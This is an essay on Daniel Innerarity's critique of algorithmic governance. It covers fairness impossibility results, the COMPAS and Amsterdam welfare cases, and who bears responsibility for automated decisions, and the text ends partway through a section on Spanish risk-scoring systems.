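# Daniel Innerarity on algorithmic bias, responsibility and the contesting of automated decisions

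## Innerarity's starting point: political critique instead of a halt or a code of ethics

Daniel Innerarity (born in Bilbao in 1959) is a Spanish political philosopher. In his recent work, he examines what happens to democratic self-government when public authorities hand decisions to software. He holds that bias and unfairness in such software are political problems, which better engineering can reduce but cannot settle. The *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* on his website lists a chair of political and social philosophy, a research post at the University of the Basque Country under the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque, and the directorship of the Institute for Democratic Governance. He also holds the chair of artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. The EUI dates that programme to 2021–2025 and names the Spanish economics ministry and the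 European Union's NextGenerationEU fund as its backers. He received Spain's National Research Prize in the Humanities in 2022.

Most of his writing on the subject comes from those years. He published an article on opaque systems, or "black boxes", in 2021 and one on justice in algorithms in 2023. He wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024) for UNESCO, and that December he published the article *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024), a defence and criticism of government by algorithm. His fullest treatment remains the book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* (2025), "A critical theory of artificial intelligence", which won the Eugenio Trías essay prize before it appeared in March. A newer book, *El futuro de la democracia* (2026), came out in May. According to its contents list, it has some forty pages on technology and democracy, including chapters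 called "Predicting the past" and "People in artificial intelligence", but it is impossible to tell from the chapter titles whether he has changed his mind.

### A decision about a benefit

Someone claiming housing benefit might enter their income, household and address on a website. Software compares the entries with public registers and the records of earlier claims found to be fraudulent to calculate a risk score. If the score is below a certain threshold, the office pays. If it is above the threshold, the office either holds the payment and sends the file to an investigator or refuses the claim. Software that makes or largely determines a decision about a person is an automated decision system. Algorithmic governance means that public authorities use such systems to carry out or prepare their decisions.

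Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain the refusal, face judgement on it and bear the consequences. Algorithmic bias is a systematic tendency in the results, such as scores that are consistently higher for people who fill in the form in a second language. Whether that tendency is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and Innerarity thinks citizens reasonably disagree about the standard. He draws his remedy for disagreement from deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions are legitimate when they result from public reasoning in which people may change their minds. Aggregation, by contrast, combines the preferences people already have without requiring anyone to reconsider.

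In *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, an interview for the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Innerarity describes a similar Dutch case, in which an algorithm mistook migrants' language errors for fraud and the benefits system turned them down. He adds that a human would have understood at once. This view is rather generous to officials, for reasons he gives in his own history of bureaucracy.

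### The old wish for impersonal decisions

States wanted to limit the personal judgement of officials long before they had computers. Once a community grows too large for anyone to survey, someone has to count, classify and set procedures, and in the 2025 book Innerarity draws on the historian Jon Agar, who traces the computer back to public administration. Thomas Hobbes had already described the state as an automaton. Between 1820 and 1840 governments began to count and classify their populations so intensively that the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of an avalanche of printed numbers. The purpose was partly moral, since bureaucracies promised to overcome the arbitrariness and inconsistency of human judgement. The historian Theodore Porter named the resulting culture a "cult of impersonality". In the December 2024 article, Innerarity remarks that administrators invented the procedures to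 limit human judgement, which people tend to forget when they contrast humane judgement with cold procedure.

Although the housing-benefit software has a long history behind it, Innerarity thinks two things are new. Digital records are easy to store, link and recombine, so an office can work with whole populations where it once worked with samples. The larger change is in who decides. An automated system may replace the clerk, whom earlier calculating machines helped, and nobody can fully predict its output. Innerarity sees a paradox in this, since people built these devices to make the world calculable and also got a new kind of unpredictability.

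He adds that a system that learns changes the way it processes data, whereas a rulebook stays the same until someone rewrites it. This makes it hard to trace the chain of authority that should run from the people to the decision. The problem is smaller for the many systems that learn once, before anyone uses them, and stay fixed until someone retrains them. An office could in principle record which version of such a system refused which claim. Opacity is a separate worry. He told UOC that one could at least ask a bureaucrat for reasons, even if the bureaucrat declined to give them.

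The case for these systems is strong, and Innerarity presents it fairly. Two claimants with the same file get the same answer, whichever office they apply to and whoever is on duty. The answer can come in seconds, which matters to someone who owes rent. An official who dislikes foreign surnames has less opportunity to act on that prejudice. Innerarity adds that government as a whole benefits, because it can quickly and cheaply do analysis that used to take a great deal of time and money, and ministries can measure what a policy achieved and correct it by trial and error. Objective procedures also protect officials, who can show that their decisions were not personal whims.

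He counters this with two familiar failures. Algorithms often reproduce, and sometimes amplify, the prejudices of the society that supplied the data, and people accept automated results so readily that they stop asking for a justification. He cites legal and media scholars for both points but does not compare error rates. He leaves open the empirical question of whether a given system treats claimants worse than the clerks it replaced.

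As a philosopher, he is more interested in a second promise, that governments might infer what citizens want from their digital traces, as platforms do with customers, instead of asking them. He calls this a "democracy of recommendations" and rejects it because it replaces the explicit will of citizens with the implicit will of consumers. It also satisfies people's desires without giving them an occasion to consider whether they want to have those desires.

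### Halt, code or critique

In the introduction to the 2025 book, Innerarity distinguishes three responses to the growing delegation of decisions to machines: a moratorium, ethical codes and political critique.

The moratorium comes from a 2023 open letter in which scientists and technology executives asked for a six-month pause in AI development. Its best argument is that law lags behind technology, and a pause would let legislators agree on criteria and set up supervisory bodies before the next systems come into use. Innerarity accepts this argument and values the letter for alerting a wide public, but he doubts almost everything else about it. He thinks rival states would not bind themselves and leading firms have no reason to risk their position. Work would continue in secret, which would make a fairly open field harder to inspect. A pause would also delay research in medicine and energy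 saving. He also finds the letter incoherent, because six months of work could hardly resolve a threat as grave as the one it describes.

That last objection is unfair to the signatories, who by his own account wanted the time to build rules and institutions. His complaint that the letter exaggerated what AI could do is also weaker now, because the systems have become much more capable since early 2025. His points about compliance and secrecy do not depend on that complaint, since they are predictions about how states and firms behave. His historical example can support either side. England's Red Flag Act of 1865 limited vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Innerarity uses it to show that societies seldom get the rules for a new technology right at the first attempt, but the Act also slowed a technology down while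 people learned what its risks were.

Ethical codes try to steer development without stopping it. The best argument for them is probably UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 states adopted in 2021. It gives countries with very different laws a common set of values, and a ministry can start applying it before its parliament has passed any legislation. Innerarity based his UNESCO report on the Recommendation. In his book a year later, he says more bluntly that a moratorium restrains development too much and ethics too little. The codes multiply and repeat one another. Many lack accountability or a tested method for putting principles into practice, and firms can use them to keep regulators away.

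Innerarity's main complaint is that a code governs how people use a technology but tends to overlook how the technology changes who decides. In his example, a search engine that ranked pages transparently and without discrimination would be ethically beyond reproach, yet a private company would still control much of the public's access to information. An ethicist could reply that a decent code would object to that concentration of power too. Innerarity limits his criticism to codes of conduct, but the line between such codes and regulation is blurred, because the UNESCO Recommendation itself calls for robust national and international regulation. His criticism is strongest against voluntary codes, and the UNESCO report is clear that self-regulation by developers has proved insufficient.

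Innerarity makes the same point more generally in his newest book. Writing about threats to democracy, he would rather rely on good institutions and regulations than on the good intentions of whoever is in charge, and he blames badly designed institutions when bad rulers do great damage. In the benefits office, who can stop the system when it goes wrong would matter more than whether its designers signed a charter.

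Innerarity chooses political critique. The term "critical theory" goes back to the Frankfurt School, the social theorists around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. Innerarity finished the book at the school's old home, the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, and in Adorno's former office he often wondered what critical theory Adorno would have written had he known today's AI. Critique means looking for the structural conditions that allow people to do the right thing or prevent them from doing it, whereas a code of ethics urges them to do it. It also means looking for ideology, which in this field he takes to be thoughtlessness more than deliberate concealment, because people stop asking what kind of reasoning the systems follow and whether another kind was available. In the case of the housing-benefit office, a critic would ask who decided that the software should look for fraud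 and not for people who never claim the benefits they are legally entitled to, who set the threshold, and which body could change it.

He prefers political critique because, he argues, the other two answers assume we already know what democracy is. Before anyone can say how to protect free political decision, we have to work out what it means when machines prepare or make so many of the decisions. He admits that such questioning almost never reaches a fully satisfying end, and that philosophers like him ask what transparency means but do not supply ways to secure it. When the interviewer from UOC asked for a path forward, he called for AI with explicit, "even political", human intervention throughout its life cycle. He also conceded that deliberative democracy is a fiction, useful because it sets a limit to the mere adding up of interests, and said he did not really know how to achieve it.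 This offers little guidance to an official who has to decide next week whether to switch a system on. But he also wants regulation, research and ethical supervision, and he regards the European Union as the quickest and most effective regulator, although by his count its AI Act took four years to pass.

The rest of the book pursues this programme in fourteen chapters, divided into three parts. The first part examines algorithmic reason through intelligence, art, data and prediction. The second is about practice and covers technology, automation, the relation between humans and machines, and transparency. The third has six chapters on political philosophy, including one on governance that shares its main headings with the December 2024 article. Urteaga (2026), a reviewer at Innerarity's own university, describes the chapter on control as an inquiry into when delegating a decision can itself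 count as controlling it. In *Reseña de Innerarity, D. (2025). Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial*, Urteaga praises the book for avoiding both technophobia and technophilia and observes that it raises more questions than it answers. Urteaga summarises every chapter and disputes none of them, so the review is better evidence of what the book covers than of how strong its arguments are.

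### Letting engineers repair the system

An engineer might consider most of this irrelevant. If the software treats poor Dutch as a sign of fraud, then someone should correct the data, test the new version on old files and put it back into use. Innerarity argues against this view throughout, although he does not list it as a fourth answer, and it has considerable advantages. A technician can rerun a program on a hundred thousand past claims and count its mistakes group by group, which nobody could do with the clerks. A correction can then reach every office on the same day. Innerarity himself says algorithms can correct human biases.

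His objection concerns the goal that the repair serves. Political questions, in his strict sense, are those that only a value judgement can resolve, while technical ones concern how to reach a given goal with the knowledge available. His example is the system that distributes pupils among New York City's schools. It can satisfy as many individual preferences as possible, aim for a balanced social mix in each school, or compromise between the two. There are good reasons for each. Better code will improve the result whichever goal the city picks, but picking the goal requires a value judgement. He wants a debate about it in which the people affected take the main part.

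This leaves engineers a larger role than his tone suggests. A legislature has often chosen the goal already. For example, a statute defines who is entitled to housing benefit, and a system that misreads the claim form is wrong under any interpretation of that statute. Innerarity accepts that algorithmic governance can be democratic when the people have expressly authorised its objectives and procedures. The dispute is about how much the law has settled. It seldom specifies how many honest claimants an office may wrongly investigate to catch one fraudster, so somebody on the project has to choose that number, usually without a vote and sometimes without noticing.

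He has another, weaker argument against waiting for better technology. *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023) addresses people who hope or fear that better data or more computing power will one day let AI run politics. In an interview with Silverio (2025), he said that machines decide excellently when data are plentiful and ambiguity is low, but that humans do better when the problem is badly structured. New machines could always disprove such a claim, and AI has taken on many badly structured problems since he made it. His view of legitimacy does not depend on the claim. In *Governance of Algorithms* (2025), he accepts that democracies tend to decide better than the alternatives, but he bases their legitimacy on the citizens' power to decide, however well or badly they use it. By that reasoning, even a benefits system that never made an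 error would need the citizens' authorisation.

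## Why he holds that fairness in algorithms is a political question

Real systems make errors, and somebody has to decide who will bear them. In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* (2023), published in the Spanish philosophy journal *Isegoría*, Innerarity argues in five steps that this decision belongs to citizens.

1. A system that learns from data needs assumptions about how the world is made up, so it cannot work without biases. The fault lies in biases that nobody notices or can correct.
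2. People are biased too, through tiredness, self-interest and group thinking, and we tend to excuse one side. Some believe that only machines are biased and that adding more humans will cure them. Others put up with discrimination more readily when it comes from a machine.
3. People who all want equality mean different things by it. A quota aims at equal results, while anonymous CVs aim at equal opportunity.
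4. No system can satisfy all these meanings at once.
5. Somebody therefore has to choose, and the choice belongs to public deliberation, not to aggregation.

Innerarity seems to have kept to this view. Pastorino's *El advenimiento del Homo algorithmicus y el eclipse del juicio* (2026) cites Innerarity's 2025 work for the claim that algorithms cannot decide which conception of justice a community should follow.

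### Two meanings of bias

The first step of the argument uses "bias" in two senses. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates bias as a neutral term in statistics from bias in the moral sense, which is unfair discrimination. A learning system needs statistical bias, but this doesn't mean that it must discriminate against anyone.

Stinson gives the example of alphabetical order, which school boards in the Toronto area used in 2020 to assign children to online classes. The boards did not hire enough teachers in time, and children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson also supervised a university mathematics exam in the hall for students at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose surnames began with Z were Asian. The ordering did no harm there, because the hall had the same desks and lighting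 as the others. The contrast between the two cases supports Innerarity's remark that justice is a property of decisions and not of algorithms. It also weakens his suggestion that discrimination is no accident in such systems, because the school boards could have avoided it by hiring the teachers first.

Innerarity also bases his pessimism about repairs on the software engineer Frederick Brooks's 1975 estimate that fixing one defect has a 20–50% chance of introducing another. But Brooks was writing about ordinary programming bugs, so his estimate is weak evidence about unfair patterns in predictions.

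His point about people is sounder. He accepts that an algorithm's bias is sometimes easier to correct than a person's prejudice, and he expects little from simply adding a human reviewer. He wants institutions to compare algorithms with people and combine them well.

### The conflict in numbers

The chapter *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness and equality as "essentially contested concepts", on which people can agree in the abstract and still differ about what they require. Innerarity makes the less obvious claim that these different requirements exclude one another. He doesn't work through a case, but a short calculation can show it.

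Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend, and the software scores two groups of 1,000 people. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| People the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flags that are right | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Reoffenders the tool misses | 200 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
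| Non-reoffenders it wrongly flags | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The tool meets predictive parity because a flag is right equally often in both groups. It also misses the same share of reoffenders in each group. But its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags, is 40% in group A and 17% in group B.

No programmer made a mistake here. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the four quantities in one equation:

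FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct and FNR the share of reoffenders the tool misses. In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 in both groups. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. FPR, PPV and FNR can all match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

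The court could require a false positive rate of 17% in both groups. If 60% of flags still had to be correct, the tool could flag only about 214 people in group A and would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders. The court could instead raise group B's rate to 40% by wrongly flagging 160 more people there, which would help nobody in group A. A defendant and a victim may well prefer different solutions, and the court cannot determine by further calculation which of them to favour.

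### COMPAS

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool from the American company Northpointe. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of people charged in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores with arrests over the next two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, against 23% of white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk.

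Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and appealed to predictive parity, which requires flags to be equally reliable for each group. ProPublica's own tables roughly support the company, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Both sides could be correct about their chosen measure. Chouldechova found that 51% of all black defendants and 39% of all white defendants in the same data reoffended. Because these rates differed, equally reliable flags had to produce some imbalance in errors between the two groups.

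According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the figures for how often flags were right, but it barely changes the false positive rates on which the accusation rests. A deeper problem is that "reoffending" here means a new arrest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher base rate for the same conduct, and no fairness measure that treats arrests as a true record of reoffending can detect this.

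Innerarity summarises the dispute loosely. He writes that one side considers the algorithm unbiased because the reoffending rate is about the same whatever the race. That was true only among people whom COMPAS had flagged, and the overall rates clearly differed. The slip matters because equal base rates would remove the conflict, and his fourth step would lose its best example. He also says the critics complained that black defendants were more likely to receive a medium or high rating, but the complaint was strong because of the people who received one and did not reoffend.

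He gives a second example from the prisons. Men reoffend more often than women, so a state obsessed with equalising the impact of predictions on the two sexes would have to keep women locked up longer. In the Broward data, however, 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended, against 61.2% of the men, so the scale used for both sexes already overstated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which the county did not use. A technical fix was therefore available, but somebody still had to accept that the two sexes would be scored differently.

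### Arrow's theorem and the question of who decides

Innerarity calls the impossibility a digital variant of Arrow's theorem, but the two results are different. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied ways of combining individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He proved that no method can do this consistently for every possible set of rankings while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and preventing any one person from dictating the result. Arrow's problem comes from combining different people's views, whereas a judge who decided alone would still face the conflict between fairness measures if she wanted both equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags.

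The comparison doesn't help his case for deliberation either. People who still disagree after a discussion have to vote, and Arrow's theorem applies to that vote too. Discussion can ease the problem if it leads people to see the options on a single scale, for example from lenient to strict, because majority voting then gives consistent results. Whether discussion has that effect in a given case is an empirical question.

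The fifth step has a larger gap. Showing that a choice requires a value judgement does not show who should make it, since courts, legislators and expert bodies all make value judgements. Innerarity's positive argument is that people's interests are not fixed before they talk to one another. The "democracy of recommendations" that he rejects would let us express our wishes without finding out whether they are compatible with anyone else's. This is a good reason not to choose a fairness standard by polling or tracking clicks, but it does not justify letting a citizens' assembly overrule a court that forbids an office to investigate people more often because of their nationality. Members of a small minority might well trust the court more than the assembly.

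He leaves room for legislators, since he says ideas of justice have to pass into laws and government measures through political procedures, but the article does not explain what courts should do. Experts also have a better claim to decide what counts as fair than he allows, because much depends on what happens after a system flags someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal rates of missed cases across groups for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention. For a clinical score that a doctor reads, it recommends calibration, meaning that a given score stands for the same risk in every group. Some disagreements about fairness may disappear once people know what the tool is for.

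### The case for technical repair

Engineers can answer that nobody needs exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let the rates differ between groups by a small margin. They found large sets of models that kept the differences in false positives, missed cases and the reliability of flags within that margin at the same time, even when base rates differed moderately. Their experiments on five real datasets supported the analysis.

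Better prediction also helps. Suppose the court's tool still caught 60% of reoffenders in both groups, but its flags were right 90% of the time. The false positive rates would fall to 6.7% and 2.9%. The gap would shrink from 23 points to less than four, which would resolve the dilemma for a court that tolerated a gap of five points.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived a general rule behind this. They assume that the scores are correct on average for the whole population, so that 30% of the people with a 30% score reoffend. Under this assumption, the weighted sum of the familiar kinds of unfairness equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between reoffenders and everyone else. In the example, group A makes up 62.5% of the reoffenders and 41.7% of everyone else, and the multiplier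 is the difference. By their formula, the improved tool would cut the total by about 30%, although opposite kinds of unfairness can cancel out in that total. In tests on the COMPAS data, they found that standard fairness corrections mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another, and increased the total when the corrections made the model less accurate.

A more radical remedy is to change the consequences of being flagged. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who adjust their conduct to the penalties and rewards they expect. An institution first equalises the error rates, then adjusts the penalties until both groups behave alike. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the conflict between the measures. However, two people with the same flag may then pay different fines because they belong to different groups. Green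 (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also considers the inequalities that precede a decision and the harm that follows it. If a flag led to help with housing instead of prison, unequal false positives would matter much less.

Other repairs also have limits. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that when base rates differ, removing group information both overall and within each outcome class leaves nothing to predict with. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study in which rebalanced data appeared to produce parity, but a check against audit data still found a disparity of about 10%.

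Innerarity would probably reply by asking, as he does in the 2023 article, whether we can say what "accuracy" means without an ethical and political judgement about which errors are most urgent to avoid. The engineers largely agree with him. Bell and colleagues say that the choice of measure depends on value judgements and call for conversations with the people affected. Elzayn and Goldin state that their rule does not determine which distribution of unfairness is right. But their results do reduce what is at stake in the choice. It is much easier for citizens to divide up a four-point gap than a 23-point one, and Innerarity gives engineers too little credit for making the problem easier.

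### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications for closer investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the result, and their story is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics of applicants, leaving out nationality, gender and age.

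The city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the original model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, against 26% of the Dutch ones. But its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 40% of the time against 33%. As with COMPAS, either group could claim that the model was biased against it, depending on the measure used.

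The developers then reweighted the training data. Among applicants who had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the rest. The gap by nationality almost vanished on the city's measure, but the gap in how often flags were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents. The equation rules out only full equality on every measure, and a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports' description of such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed is too strong.

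Between June and August 2023 the model screened live applications, and the whole pilot covered nearly 1,600. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators, though it was meant to send fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding people who warranted investigation. The city official in charge of social affairs stopped the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

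Part of this failure was bad engineering. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population, so the threshold was too low for real applicants. Raising it would have been easy. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction, and 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing subgroups. The tests also showed that the caseworkers themselves wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Innerarity warns against excusing this kind of human bias, and the city returned to it when it dropped the model.

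The objections of the Participation Council support him more directly. The council, an advisory body of 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, among them age. In March 2022 it still asked the city to end the experiment. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". Satisfying the fairness measures would not have met that objection, because a model can subject every group equally to needless suspicion. The city continued the experiment, and elected councillors heard about the pilot only in the month planned for its launch. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had never applied.

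The case is also awkward for a theory of deliberation, because Innerarity expects discussion to change what people want. Three meetings failed to win over the Participation Council, and the pilot's manager doubted that it would ever have agreed. One side wanted a fairer model and the other wanted no model, so somebody with authority had to decide between them.

### Machines that help people change their minds

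Innerarity complains that algorithmic governance registers our interests without making us reflect on them. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher of deliberation Jürgen Habermas, is a good test of this complaint. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

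The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together after the exchange. The researchers obtained similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. So an algorithm can help people revise their preferences, and Innerarity's claim is too broad. His contrast between aggregation and deliberation is also too sharp, because this system aggregates predicted rankings to keep a deliberation going.

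He could fairly object that the participants read a polished text instead of arguing with one another, and that their views could converge without their reasons getting better. They also discussed general policy questions, and no authority had to act on their conclusions. A group weighing false positives against missed frauds for its own city might find it harder to agree.

In his 2023 article, Innerarity describes an algorithm as optimising a goal that somebody has already specified, with no room for ambiguity. This describes COMPAS and Smart Check well, but the language models of 2026 raise doubts about it as a general account of the technology. A user can give a language model a vague instruction, get back several meanings of equality and a question about which one is intended, and change the answer by objecting. Innerarity partly anticipated this. He cites the computer scientist Stuart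 Russell's criticism that AI research had paid too little attention to uncertainty about goals, and he hoped that computing and deliberative theory might converge on the problem. His description still fits the training of these models, since developers set the targets.

Tolerance of ambiguity also creates a political problem that he did not foresee. Amsterdam had to write down its fairness standard before anyone could test the model against it, so critics could see which standard it had chosen and attack it. An office that told a language model to treat applicants fairly would not have to state a standard, and the model might apply a different one to each file.

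## Who answers when an automated system decides

A claimant whom a caseworker wrongly refuses housing benefit can at least find out who made the decision. When software makes it, the supplier may point to the threshold the office chose, the office to the score, and the minister to a contract that a predecessor signed. In the 2025 book, Innerarity asks who is making the decision in cases where apparently nobody is.

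Who answers for an automated decision depends on whether one is looking for blame or accountability. Blame normally requires that a person could have foreseen and prevented the harm, but an organization can be accountable even if nobody in it behaved badly. Many legal systems similarly hold owners accountable for a dog's first bite, even if they did nothing wrong.

### Several makers, one decision

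Innerarity thinks that people and machines make these decisions together, so he excuses neither. People choose the data, the goal and the threshold. A learning system then develops partly outside its designers' control, and an official acts on the result.

In the December 2024 article, Innerarity writes that the final responsibility for making society just lies with human decisions, and that a people unable to supervise algorithmic decisions in some way does not govern itself. The UNESCO report reserves the choice of society's goals for people who have democratic legitimacy and take on political and legal responsibility, a point Innerarity credits to Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who wrote the report's foreword. Algorithms may therefore be used to prepare decisions, but people must make the final ones.

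This does not commit him to requiring a person in every automated process. One heading in the book's chapter on automation is "Too many humans in the loop", and in its introduction he asks whether not having to decide can be an advantage. In *Las máquinas, las instituciones y la democracia*, Innerarity (2023) lists the demand for people in every automated process among the reactions to broken trust, alongside the wish to check all information for ourselves. He seeks a form of control between the illusion of total command and surrender, an idea he takes from the sociologist of science Helga Nowotny. He again uses the Red Flag Act as an example, because people later controlled fast cars through safer designs and better rules.

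Innerarity asks when delegation counts as control. Parliaments delegate to ministers all the time, and they keep control because they can question ministers and remove them. The UNESCO report similarly compares data said to represent us with a political mandate, which voters can challenge, monitor and revoke. By this standard, a council that lets software approve simple housing claims still controls the process if it sets the rules, sees the errors and can switch the software off. It can easily lose that last ability by dismissing its caseworkers, because switching the software off would then stop the payments.

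The main objection to Innerarity is that if everyone shares responsibility, perhaps nobody bears it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a public decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Innerarity is vulnerable to this objection because he tends to assign final responsibility to "humans" or "citizens", which leaves a claimant with no specific person or institution to complain to.

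Part of the objection has a legal answer. Where several parties are jointly and severally liable, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, who must then recover the others' shares. Sharing responsibility then gives the victim more people to turn to. But this requires a legal rule, and Innerarity doesn't propose one. The obvious rule would make the authority that issues the decision answer for it first, whatever it later recovers from its supplier. That would fit his views well, and the claimant would know whom to pursue.

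### Supervision before the damage

In the UNESCO report, Innerarity argues that independent supervisors must act before problems arise, because large companies can usually pay a fine quickly, whatever its size, and because it is often difficult or impossible to restore the earlier situation once a technology is in use. He still wants penalties, but he doesn't think they are enough.

The first reason is too sweeping. European data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, enough to concern any board. The argument works better against public bodies, which he does not mention here. When a regulator fines a tax office, the money moves from one part of the state to another, and no official loses money. The second reason is stronger. A refund does not return the home a family lost because the state wrongly demanded money.

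Early supervision also has limits. A supervisor who approved Amsterdam's Smart Check because of its test results would have made a mistake that only the live pilot revealed. The case is a better argument for human intervention throughout a system's life cycle, which Innerarity called for in his interview with UOC, than for a single check at the start.

### Is there a gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do after it has adapted to its surroundings, so it would be unjust to blame them. The machine cannot be blamed either, so society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

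Innerarity accepts the argument's first half, that learning systems blur the chain of responsibility. The weak step is to infer that people are not responsible for a particular error because they did not predict it. Someone who installs a system knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen to take a risk, and we can ask whether that choice was reasonable. If everyone took proper care, some errors may be no one's fault, but a law can still assign accountability in advance to whoever profits from the system or uses it to exercise power.

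Much of the software in public offices is also easier to understand than the machines Matthias describes. The two Spanish tools discussed below apply scoring rules that people wrote and can revise. Matthias's argument applies better to an agent built on a large language model, because such an agent may take steps that neither its developer nor its user specified.

In *Moral zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz describes a moral zombie as something that behaves like a moral agent but feels nothing. She argues that an algorithm cannot understand what it means to hurt someone because it cannot feel pleasure or pain, so it is neither morally autonomous nor accountable for its decisions.

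López Blanco (2026) concludes in *La inteligencia artificial* that the risks of AI come from the judgement of the people who design, launch and manage it, not from any supposed will of the machines, so regulation should address people rather than algorithms. According to Letras Libres, the magazine that published the essay, he is a former Spanish secretary of state for telecommunications and a former director of public affairs at Telefónica. The best thing about his position is that it leaves no organisation an excuse, because every system has people who commissioned it, approved it and could have turned it off.

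Innerarity agrees that humans bear final responsibility, but he would not treat the system as a mere instrument. Véliz's argument is also compatible with that of Matthias, who never proposed blaming the machine. Showing that an algorithm cannot be held responsible does not establish which person should be. Listing the people involved does not settle how duties are divided among them, since each may have done a small job competently. In practice, regulating people also cannot be separated from regulating algorithms. A rule that requires a manufacturer to sell safe software is directed at a person, but a court can apply it only by examining the software.

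### The official next to the machine

When an automated system fails, someone usually gets the blame, often the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, a human operator with little control may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

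In 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was convicted. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault for looking at her phone, but the US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber for its poor safety procedures and for failing to deal with people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

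Innerarity doubts that simply adding a human reviewer is enough, a view close to Elish's. Two Spanish systems show how often such reviewers depart from the automated score.

The Interior Ministry has run VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. In the version that police used until early 2025, an officer answered 35 questions after a woman filed a complaint, and the software calculated a risk level, from negligible to extreme, that determined how much protection she got. Officers could raise the level but not lower it. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation in 2022 found that officers kept the calculated level in 95% of cases.

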